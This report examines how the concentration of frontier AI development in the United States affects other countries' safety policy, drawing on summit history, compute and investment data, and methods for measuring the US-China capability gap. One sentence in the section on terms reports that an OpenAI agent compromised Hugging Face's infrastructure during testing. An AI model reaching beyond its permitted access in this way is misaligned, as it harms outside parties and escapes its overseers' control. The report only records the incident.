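# The concentration of frontier AI development in the United States and its effect on other countries' safety policy

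## The claim and the background to it

A handful of companies, most of them American, build the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. Chinese developers are some months behind, and European developers are further behind. Nearly every other government therefore makes safety policy for AI systems whose developers work under another country's laws. Politicians and officials disagree sharply about how to respond. Some argue that caution would do the United States too much harm, some that regulation would do other countries too much harm, and others that governments must find a way to deal with companies based abroad.

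The factual claim behind these positions varies in strength. The weakest version concerns only the United States. JD Vance, the American vice president, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that his country "is the leader in AI" (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). Others make the claim about companies. *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (The Business Times, 2026) described nearly all of the world's biggest AI companies as American.

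A stronger version of the claim adds that only China competes with the United States. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Segal calls the AI world "bipolar". He counts forty notable AI models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. He puts the American share of the world's AI chip clusters, by performance, at about 75 per cent in May 2025, with China second at 15 per cent. "Notable" is a looser standard than "most capable", so the model count shows breadth rather than leadership. The chip figures fit "bipolar" rather badly, because China's share was much closer to the remaining 10 per cent held by all other countries combined than to the American share.

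The strongest version of the claim is that other countries have little to regulate, or little say over the rules. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, makes this complaint on behalf of the rest of the world. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, argues more cautiously that the countries that control the best models, the chips and the data centres will probably have the most influence over the rules, but that the others keep some role. The caution is right, because the strongest version does not follow from the weaker ones. A country with no developer of its own may still have millions of people who use AI models, and its laws apply to them and to the businesses that serve them.

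### Terms

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) brought the word "frontier" into diplomacy in November 2023. It applied the word to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also included some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, but "frontier model" now usually means a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached at the time. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Because the standard is relative, a country whose models improve every year can still fall behind the frontier if models elsewhere improve faster.

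Developing a model means training it on data, adjusting its behaviour and testing it before release. Deploying it means offering it to users or building it into a product. The two often happen in different countries. For example, a bank in Madrid that uses an American model to answer its customers is deploying in Spain a model trained elsewhere. A government without frontier developers can regulate deployment on its own territory much as it regulates imported cars or medicines, but it has far less control over what a company does before release, when some of the danger arises. In the summer of 2026, an AI agent (a program that acts with little human supervision) belonging to the American developer OpenAI compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kumari lists this among the incidents that occurred during testing rather than ordinary use.

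Even the developer has less control over an open-weight model. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) stresses the advantages: start-ups need not depend on one provider, businesses and governments can keep sensitive data at home, and academics can run experiments that require the weights. Users of a closed model can reach it only through a service that the developer or a partner runs, so a government that wants the model changed or withdrawn can approach a company. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copies of it.

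Computing power, or "compute", means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. The need for it is a major reason so few countries have frontier developers. Many leaders of these companies believe in "scaling laws", which hold that performance rises at a predictable rate as developers increase the size of the model, the data and the computing power. If that holds, only those who can pay for very large data centres and the electricity to run them can compete at the frontier. Segal adds that developers may use advanced models to build better ones, in which case the gap between the leaders and everyone else could become too wide to close. "Middle powers" are countries other than the United States and China with enough wealth, market size or expertise to influence AI policy. The European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states each hope for an advantage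 in some part of the supply chain, such as energy, chips or talent. Segal doubts these hopes because the gap may become too wide.

Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, to certain countries. The American controls are directed mainly at China, but they bind other countries too. In the 2025 plan, the White House proposed using location-checking features on AI chips to verify that the chips were not in "countries of concern", and extending controls from whole chip-making machines to their component systems. It also wanted allies to adopt the American controls, under threat of tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, through which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology.

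Chip controls do not by themselves prevent distillation, which is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer's model gains some of the stronger model's ability without the developer repeating all the work behind it. This requires access to the stronger model's answers but not its weights. Distillation is one reason a capability gap, the difference between two countries' best models in test points or in months, may shrink even when the difference in computing power does not. A gap measured in months is also called the leading country's lead.

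### From Bletchley to the dispute over slowing down

International diplomacy on frontier AI began with a broad show of agreement. The British government invited ministers and company executives to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and announced that 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union had agreed a declaration (UK government, 2023). The signatories called many AI risks "inherently international in nature", warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and said that developers of frontier systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. Each government would build its own policies, which might differ with national circumstances, and the signatories did not promise common rules.

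The industry's concentration in the United States was already plain on the second day. In a statement on testing the next generation of models, the UK government (2023) named ten participating companies and laboratories, eight of them American. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google, so the French company Mistral AI was the only one neither American nor American-owned. The eleven government participants included the European Union but not China. The group that discussed testing was smaller than the group that had agreed on the danger, and it consisted of the United States, its allies and partners, and mostly American firms.

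In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Its performance rivalled that of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and anyone could download it. The release suggested that American developers had a smaller lead than many had thought. It also made available a strong model that could not be governed by rules that depend on the developer's continuing control. In the weeks that followed, several governments began to rally around "national champions" of their own.

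The next month France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris, on 10 and 11 February. The organisers had widened the agenda from catastrophic risk to investment, jobs and the environment. Vance went further, telling the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He attributed American leadership to an open regulatory environment, and promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips. *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) describes the speech as a criticism of Europe. Some Europeans were already moving towards his position. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the same summit that Europe should simplify its rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world".

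The summit closed with a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which 61 countries and regional blocs signed, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. France, China and India signed it, but Britain and the United States did not, the BBC reported in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The two governments' stated reasons for refusing were nearly opposite. The Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity, according to CSIS. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions of national security. A spokesperson quoted in Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* said that Britain agreed with much of the text, and it did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit.

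In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race". It opens by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Its measures include fewer federal rules, faster permits for data centres, and a campaign against "burdensome regulations" in bodies such as the United Nations and the G7. The plan treats allies mainly as customers, for whom the government would assemble packages of American chips, models and applications.

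The plan calls for a federal centre to test frontier models for help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and argues that the risks in American models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. The plan's commercial side has proved more awkward for other countries. Vivek Chilukuri, one of the experts who annotated the plan for the Center for a New American Security's *Noteworthy* (2025), saw a tension between calling for "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology. He noted that foreign governments already worried about their dependence on American cloud providers and about Washington's use of economic leverage.

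On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can keep up. President Trump rejected the idea within days, and the disagreement soon spread to foreign ministries. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that by late September the United States opposed global controls, while China did not object to international oversight within the United Nations.

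### Three conclusions from one claim

That same September, three officials drew three different conclusions from American leadership.

Trump argued that the leading country must not slow down. In remarks that Kumari takes from Reuters, he said the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". This is a version of the undercutting argument, which holds that a safety measure in one country achieves little, or does harm, because development goes on faster elsewhere. The American lead alone does not establish his conclusion, which also assumes that China would not slow down in turn, that it is close enough to overtake the United States, and that second place would be worse than whatever a faster pace puts at risk.

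On 1 September 2026, at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios asked other governments to endorse the "Carolina Principles", under which they would avoid writing entirely new regulations for AI and keep new rules for truly "novel" situations. He told reporters that China had signed, but he did not supply a copy, and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to a request for comment. On this view, countries without frontier developers should not burden or repel those of other countries. Vance had said more bluntly in Paris that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

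The argument has some force from a smaller country's point of view. Vance pointed out that some firms had blocked European users to avoid the costs of the EU's data protection law. Segal, who is no advocate for the companies, also thinks they could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over regulation. But the advice comes from the government that hosts the companies, and The Business Times noted that it largely matches what the companies want. It is also good advice only if access to the models is worth more to a country than protection from them, which depends on how dangerous the models are.

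The British government has moved towards a third conclusion, that countries must find ways to reach developers abroad. In mid-September its business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that Britain "needs access" to American and Chinese models to protect itself and to regulate in the right way (LBC, *The UK 'needs access' to US and Chinese AI models*). The prime minister's spokesman said that the risks "cross borders". If a model trained in California can help someone attack a hospital in Leeds, Britain's lack of frontier developers is a reason to try to reach developers abroad. In October the government tabled a clause that, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

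Some responses don't fit under these headings. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said in late September that the risks had grown and that countries must build up their defences (Stan, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, 2026). A country can strengthen its networks and hospitals without any developer's cooperation. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, combined work at home on testing models with research cooperation abroad, arguing that no country can handle AI safety alone (The Straits Times, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

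The US government can consistently refuse to slow down and ask other countries not to regulate, since both positions let American companies set the pace. Britain has a harder choice, because the access Reynolds wants is easiest to get from willing companies, and threatening them with inspections may make them less willing. Without that threat, however, the British government has only their goodwill to rely on. Breese reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that British ministers were still struggling in early October 2026 to agree on how far their rules should go and which risks they should address.

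## Where frontier AI is developed

The concentration of frontier AI development can be measured by the location of the companies that train the best models, their chips, their funding, their researchers, or the factories that make the chips. The United States leads on most of these measures, though by very different margins, and it depends on Taiwan to make the chips. The distinctions matter for safety policy because the law of the developer's home country is usually the one that applies before a model's release, while computing power and capital are better guides to who could catch up if the leading companies slowed down.

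### Counting models

The strictest count of frontier models includes only those that were the most capable in the world when they were released. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and the hardware behind them, ranks models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It found that American developers had produced every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average. This count does not measure how close other countries are, because a country that stayed one month behind for three years would have no frontier models, the same as a country with no AI industry.

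The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses a looser standard. It lists 50 "notable" models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and 2 from Europe, one French and one British. The list comes from Epoch, whose staff choose by hand models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations.

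The list is a poor guide to trends because Epoch keeps adding older models to it, so the total for 2024 has grown since Segal's source counted it. Segal's counts for 2024 were lower for both large countries, which makes both appear to have sped up in 2025, but Stanford HAI reports that the number of new notable models fell in every major region that year.

Notable models come from few companies as well as few countries. In 2025, OpenAI released 19 and Google 12, for a combined total of 31, one more than China's total. Alibaba led the Chinese companies with 11. Of the 95 notable models released worldwide, universities produced one on their own.

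A third way of counting uses the amount of training computation instead of judgements about importance. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) includes any system whose training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, which costs at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. That threshold is now so low that a country could have dozens of large-scale systems and no frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that training Qwen-7B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2023, took about 10²³ operations. Its estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶, or five thousand times as many, though Epoch labels that figure speculative.

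### Deciding a model's country

Counts of AI models by country use different rules for assigning models to countries. Stanford HAI credits a country if at least one author of the paper introducing the model works for an institution based there, so it can count an international project twice. Our World in Data uses the location of the authors' primary organisation.

How models are assigned to countries matters most for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American owner. Epoch AI lists DeepMind's recent models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. It lists Gopher under the United Kingdom alone, because DeepMind completed that model in 2021, two years before Google merged the London laboratory with its American AI group. Stanford HAI includes DeepMind's research under Google in its count by company, and credits Britain with one notable model in its count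 by country. Researchers in London probably worked on more than one of Google's twelve notable models, so the British figure looks too low by Stanford's own rule.

Google DeepMind is best described as an American developer that does much of its work in Britain. Its Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, has the highest score in an Epoch table whose newest models date from December 2025, with 153.99 against 152.03 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Europe had a share in that model if developers are classified by where their laboratories are, but had nothing at the frontier if they are classified by ownership. Ownership is the better guide for safety policy, since the parent company can decide what to release and where to move the work. But Britain does have legal jurisdiction over a frontier developer's offices and staff, while France and Germany have no laboratory of comparable standing within their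 jurisdiction.

An American company might also train a model in a data centre abroad. Stanford HAI records that Google plans to invest $6.4 billion in cloud infrastructure in Germany from 2026 to 2029, and that Microsoft has pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India. If Google trained a frontier model in Germany, Epoch would still list the model as American, but anyone counting chips by location would count them under Germany. The German government would have powers over the building and its electricity supply, but these would matter mainly during training, because Google could afterwards copy the weights to another country and run the model there.

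Epoch AI has two entries for DeepSeek-V3.2, one of them for a copy running on Fireworks, an American hosting service, and it lists both as Chinese. That label correctly identifies the developer's country, but it doesn't help determine who can control the Fireworks copy, because American law applies to the host and DeepSeek cannot recall the weights.

Some models also combine work from more than one country. DeepSeek built one of its smaller models by further training Llama, a model from the American company Meta, on the outputs of its own R1. Epoch lists the result as Chinese. National labels fit closed frontier models, which one company trains from scratch and runs itself, much better than they fit models built from other models.

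### Computing power

Analysts measure AI computing power in "H100 equivalents," the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would deliver the same performance. Stanford HAI puts the world total at about 17.1 million at the end of 2025 and says it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Segal's figure of 15 per cent for China is based on the locations of known AI chip clusters in May 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's cluster data up to July 2025, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only systems Epoch could verify and information about Chinese infrastructure is scarce.

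Epoch AI has since published two estimates using other methods. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides the chips by owner. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, with Google alone holding about a quarter. Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent. *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) gives the newest figures, based largely on customs records. Of AI computing power since 2022, 72 per cent has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself.

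The estimates of the Chinese share, at 15, 5 and then 10 per cent, cover different sets of chips, so they do not show that the share fell and then recovered. The 5 per cent figure, which counts chips by owner, leaves out smuggled ones. Epoch AI has separately estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of all the computing power in the country. Adding it to the chips that Chinese companies bought openly gives a share of about 9 per cent, close to the newest figure. The 15 per cent figure deserves the least weight of the three because it came from a count of clusters with patchy coverage.

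None of these estimates shows how much computing power each country's developers use. Chinese companies can rent chips in data centres outside China, which American export controls generally permit with some restrictions, and Epoch AI does not count those chips in either its smuggling estimate or its estimate by owner. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies. Epoch AI also thinks that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, but its frontier developers do not necessarily train with seven times as much.

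The size of individual sites is a better indicator of capacity for frontier training, which needs very many chips working together. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Money, data centres and researchers

The gaps are even wider for private capital. The table shows Stanford HAI figures for 2025. The European total for researchers is the sum for the ten European countries in its data.

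| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Part of it for generative AI | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Growth in private AI investment since 2024 | 160% | 32% | 7% |
| Newly funded AI companies | 1,953 | 161 | Britain 172, Germany 92, France 84 |
| Data centres of all kinds | 5,427 | 449 | Germany 529, Britain 523, France 322 |
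| AI authors and inventors | 220,520 | not covered | about 165,000 |

Private investment here means financing rounds, such as venture capital rounds, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. It excludes what established companies like Google and Alibaba spend on AI from their own revenue. A few very large rounds dominate the total. OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025 was nearly twice the European total for the year, and Anthropic's $13 billion round in September exceeded the total for China.

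Figures for private investment also leave out much of the Chinese state's money. The Chinese government invests through "guidance funds", which are meant to earn a return and serve its industrial priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than all the private AI investment China has attracted since 2013. Spread evenly over those years, this comes to less than $8 billion a year. Adding that to China's private investment in 2025 would bring its total to about $20 billion, a fourteenth of the American figure.

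The funds probably spent more in later years than in earlier ones, and in March 2025 China announced another state fund, of $138 billion, for AI and other advanced technologies. Even if that whole fund had gone to AI within the year, the Chinese total would have been about half the American one. The 23-to-1 ratio of private investment is misleading because it leaves out state money, but the United States still spends more. The American government invests much less than the Chinese government does. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024.

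Revenue, which pays for the next generation of models, is similarly unequal. Epoch AI found that six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

The data centre figures are the least useful in the table because they count buildings regardless of size or contents. An ordinary data centre may hold company records and websites and have hardly any AI chips. Germany and Britain each have more data centres than China in this count, yet Epoch AI describes the German and French roles in AI computing as marginal.

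The figures for researchers have a different weakness, which is that the company that collected them does not cover China. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, writes that the United States has by far the most AI researchers and developers of any country. That may be true, but these data cannot establish it. Publications suggest that China also has a great many. Stanford HAI found that the number of Chinese papers among the hundred most-cited in AI rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, while the number of American papers fell from 64 to 46.

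The number of researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, most steeply in the last year. The country still had the largest net inflow of any covered in 2025, with a twelve-month average of 26 people compared with about 5 for Britain, but this was down from a peak of about 325 in 2022. These flows are tiny beside the 220,000 people already in the country, so they can hardly affect where companies build frontier models this year or next, though a decade of decline would matter much more.

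### The chip supply

Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated than model development, but in Taiwan rather than the United States. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, including those designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia's chips alone account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The chips also need fast memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC's expansion in the United States began operating in 2025, but Stanford HAI still describes the world's AI hardware as dependent on one company in Taiwan.

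A war or a major earthquake in Taiwan would interrupt American AI development, but it would not necessarily help China catch up. Epoch AI modeled a shock in Taiwan by tracing chips through the two economies, and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply.

Taiwan is indispensable to frontier AI, although it has no frontier developer. It is unclear that this gives Taiwan a say in how developers behave. TSMC could refuse to supply an American company that neglected safety, but it would lose one of its best customers, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence.

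### Europe

Europe has the people to develop frontier AI but far less capital than the United States. The ten European countries in Stanford HAI's data have three-quarters as many AI authors and inventors as the United States, although this count includes many people who have never worked on a large model. In 2025, Europe attracted 7 per cent as much private AI investment as the United States and produced two notable models, compared with fifty in the United States.

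Apart from Google DeepMind, the European company nearest the frontier is Mistral AI, in Paris. Its Mistral Medium 3, released on 7 May 2025, scored 134.88 in Epoch AI's table. The first American model to score higher was OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, which scored 135.25. On this measure Mistral was just under eight months behind. The gap in points was considerable because American developers had progressed rapidly in the meantime. OpenAI's o3, released three weeks before Mistral's model, scored 146.76, nearly 12 points higher.

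The eight-month lag is only a central estimate. Epoch's confidence interval for Mistral Medium 3 runs from 124.93 to 136.49. At the bottom of that range, the model would be slightly weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and Mistral would have been 26 months behind. At the top, the first American model to pass it would be OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and the lag would be five months. Even the range of five to 26 months is too narrow, because it ignores the confidence intervals for the American scores.

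It is more certain that Mistral was behind China. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, scored 139.33, and the bottom of its interval is just above the top of Mistral's.

Mistral had been closer to the frontier a year earlier. In July 2024 its Mistral Large 2 scored 128.25, almost the same as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May. That was about four points below the best model in the table at the time. Over the next ten months Mistral's best score rose by nearly 7 points, while the best score overall rose by more than 14.

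Mistral Medium 3 is the latest Mistral model with a score on this version of the index. The table also lists Magistral Small 1.1, from June 2025, but without a score. Gemini 3 Pro, the top model, scores 19 points higher than Mistral Medium 3 but came out six months later, so the gap overstates Mistral's lag if the company improved in between.

Lack of computing power is the usual explanation for Europe's position, and Epoch's estimates of training compute partly support it. Mistral Large 2 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the same as GPT-4, which came out sixteen months earlier. Grok 3, which xAI released seven months after Mistral Large 2, took roughly seventeen times as many. But computing power cannot explain why DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored 8 points higher than Mistral Large 2, because it took only about a sixth as many operations to train. DeepSeek had five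 more months to learn from other developers' work, which may account for some of the difference.

Current estimates of Europe's share of that computing power are rough. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a Japanese bank's chart that cites Epoch and the Federal Reserve, puts the European Union below 5 per cent. It gives round numbers and no method, so it indicates an order of magnitude at best. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future, assumes that the continent will have about 5 per cent in 2031. To keep a constant share, Europe would have to expand its computing power as fast as the rest of the world. Some of the computing power built there will belong to American companies such as Google, which plans to invest in Germany.

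Europe has one part of the supply chain that nobody can yet replace, because the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and TSMC cannot expand its production of the best AI chips without them. This gives the Netherlands some influence over how quickly the world's computing power grows, but very little over what a particular developer does with chips it already has.

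Britain's main strength, besides Google DeepMind, is evaluation, which means testing models for dangerous abilities and for failures of their safeguards. The government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has tested American developers' models before release. Evaluation depends far more on skilled researchers than on enormous data centres, so it suits Britain, which like the rest of Europe is better supplied with researchers than with data centres.

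## How far Chinese models are behind American ones

Estimates of the capability gap between the United States and China ranged from nothing to nine months in 2026. Stanford HAI wrote that the gap in model performance had "effectively closed", because the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in a popular ranking that March. At the beginning of May, the American government's AI testing centre put DeepSeek's newest model eight months behind. In October a market analyst announced that the gap was at a record low of 3 per cent, and in late November a technology news site warned that it might reach nine months.

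Estimates of the gap differ because the people who compare the models use different tests, express the result as either a percentage or a length of time, and do not always compare the same models. The models themselves did not change enough within the year to explain the differences. The choice of test alone can change the result a great deal. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind American models on one index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on another.

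### Counting the gap in months

Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single level of ability. Each test has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best predict the models' actual scores. The index can therefore include models that have not taken every test.

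To turn these scores into a lag, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on a given day and works out how long ago the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. It repeats this for every day and averages the results. The longest lag was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. The shortest was four months.

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer sets a new national record, then drops at once. By December 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed o3, which OpenAI had released in April, so the lag had reached about eight months. A figure from the week before a big Chinese release can be months longer than one from the week after, even if both countries are improving at the same steady rate.

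Two models rarely have the same score, so analysts must also choose which American model to count from. DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) scored higher than OpenAI's o1-mini (September 2024) and lower than o1 (December 2024). The gap is four months counting from o1-mini and one month counting from o1. Epoch's minimum of four months matches the count from o1-mini.

The table shows both lags for six Chinese models, using Epoch AI's scores up to the summer of 2026. The shorter lag is measured from the first American model that scored higher than the Chinese model, and the longer lag from the last American record-holder that scored lower.

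| Chinese model | Developer | Release in 2026 | Epoch score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 27 January | 148.2 | 5.7 to 7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 20 April | 151.0 | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April | 149.2 | 8.5 to 10.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 19 May | 153.6 | 5.2 to 6.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June | 152.0 | 6.9 to 8.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July | 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

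The three Kimi models and Qwen3.7-Max each set a record for Chinese models and were four to eight months behind American ones at release. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were further behind because they were probably not the best Chinese models of their time. Kimi K2.6 came out four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored higher, although their uncertainty ranges overlap. Measuring the gap with DeepSeek's models, as much of the press has done since R1, therefore makes China look further behind than measuring it with the best Chinese model.

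The scores in the table are not precise to one decimal place. Epoch's 90 per cent confidence interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the true score were at the bottom of that range, the lag would be seven months, because the first American model to surpass it would have been OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025. If it were at the top, the lag would be under three months. Epoch also revises its scores as new test results come in. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 144.6 points in the table that ended in December 2025 and has 146.5 in the newer one. The best American scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that revision equals about seven weeks of American progress.

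Converting points into months can also go wrong because American scores rise in jumps, so a model can fall several points behind in a single week. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. This is nearly a comparison between China and the United States, since most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But at 14 points a year, 8 points should be almost seven months of progress. Epoch likens the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Four months and 8 points may both be correct because of the jumps, but they give rather different impressions of the gap.

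All of these lags measure how long ago American developers were where Chinese developers are now. scaling01 distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, which is how long Chinese developers will take to reach the current American level. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that Epoch had not scored but that scaling01 puts at about 161 points. If the Chinese trend continues, Chinese models will reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview, with a likely range of about nine to 14 months. This forecast rests on an estimated score, so it deserves less confidence than the backward-looking figures. Someone who says "five months" and someone who says "eleven months" may agree on the facts but be measuring different gaps.

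Published comparisons start from a model's announcement or release, so they miss models that developers have built but not yet shown. Anthropic's employees, for example, had been using a version of Mythos Preview since February. If American companies hold their best models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the real gap is wider than the measured one. scaling01 thinks this is happening, because American developers test their models more thoroughly for safety and face legal uncertainty about releasing them. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check how long Chinese companies hold their models back.

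### CAISI's formula

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tests AI models for the American government. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. Like Epoch, CAISI borrows its method from the statistics of school examinations, treating each model as a student and each task in a test as an exam question. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability, θ, minus the task's difficulty, δ:

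*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ))

A model's chance of solving a task is a logistic function of the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. The chance is one half when the two are equal, and it approaches one as ability rises above difficulty and zero as ability falls below it. CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

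OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400) ≈ 14.1). If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it about 7 per cent of the time.

The gap is much smaller on an easier task. If GPT-5.5 solves the task 99 per cent of the time, its odds of success are 99 to one. Dividing by 14 gives DeepSeek odds of seven to one, or a success rate of about 88 per cent. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of 43 percentage points on the harder task and less than 12 on the easier one, so almost any two good models will get similar scores on a test made up mostly of easy tasks.

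CAISI's results for individual tests, given as percentages of tasks solved, vary in this way. Claude Opus 4.6 is an Anthropic model from February 2026.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond (postgraduate science questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| FrontierScience (harder science problems) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
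| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

Chinese models appear to have caught up with American ones in mathematics, but they appear far behind on PortBench, the abstract puzzles and the cybersecurity challenges.

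Difficulty cannot fully explain why the gap is larger on some tests than on others. GPT-5.5 scores about the same on FrontierScience, SWE-Bench Verified, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, so these tests are about equally hard for it. DeepSeek V4 Pro is within seven points of GPT-5.5 on FrontierScience and SWE-Bench Verified but more than 30 points behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Unlike the first two tests, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used have tasks that are not public.

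### Developers' own results

A "held-out" test is one whose tasks are kept from developers. A model may have seen a public test's questions during training, or its developer may have trained it on very similar ones. Either will raise its score without improving its other work as much. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

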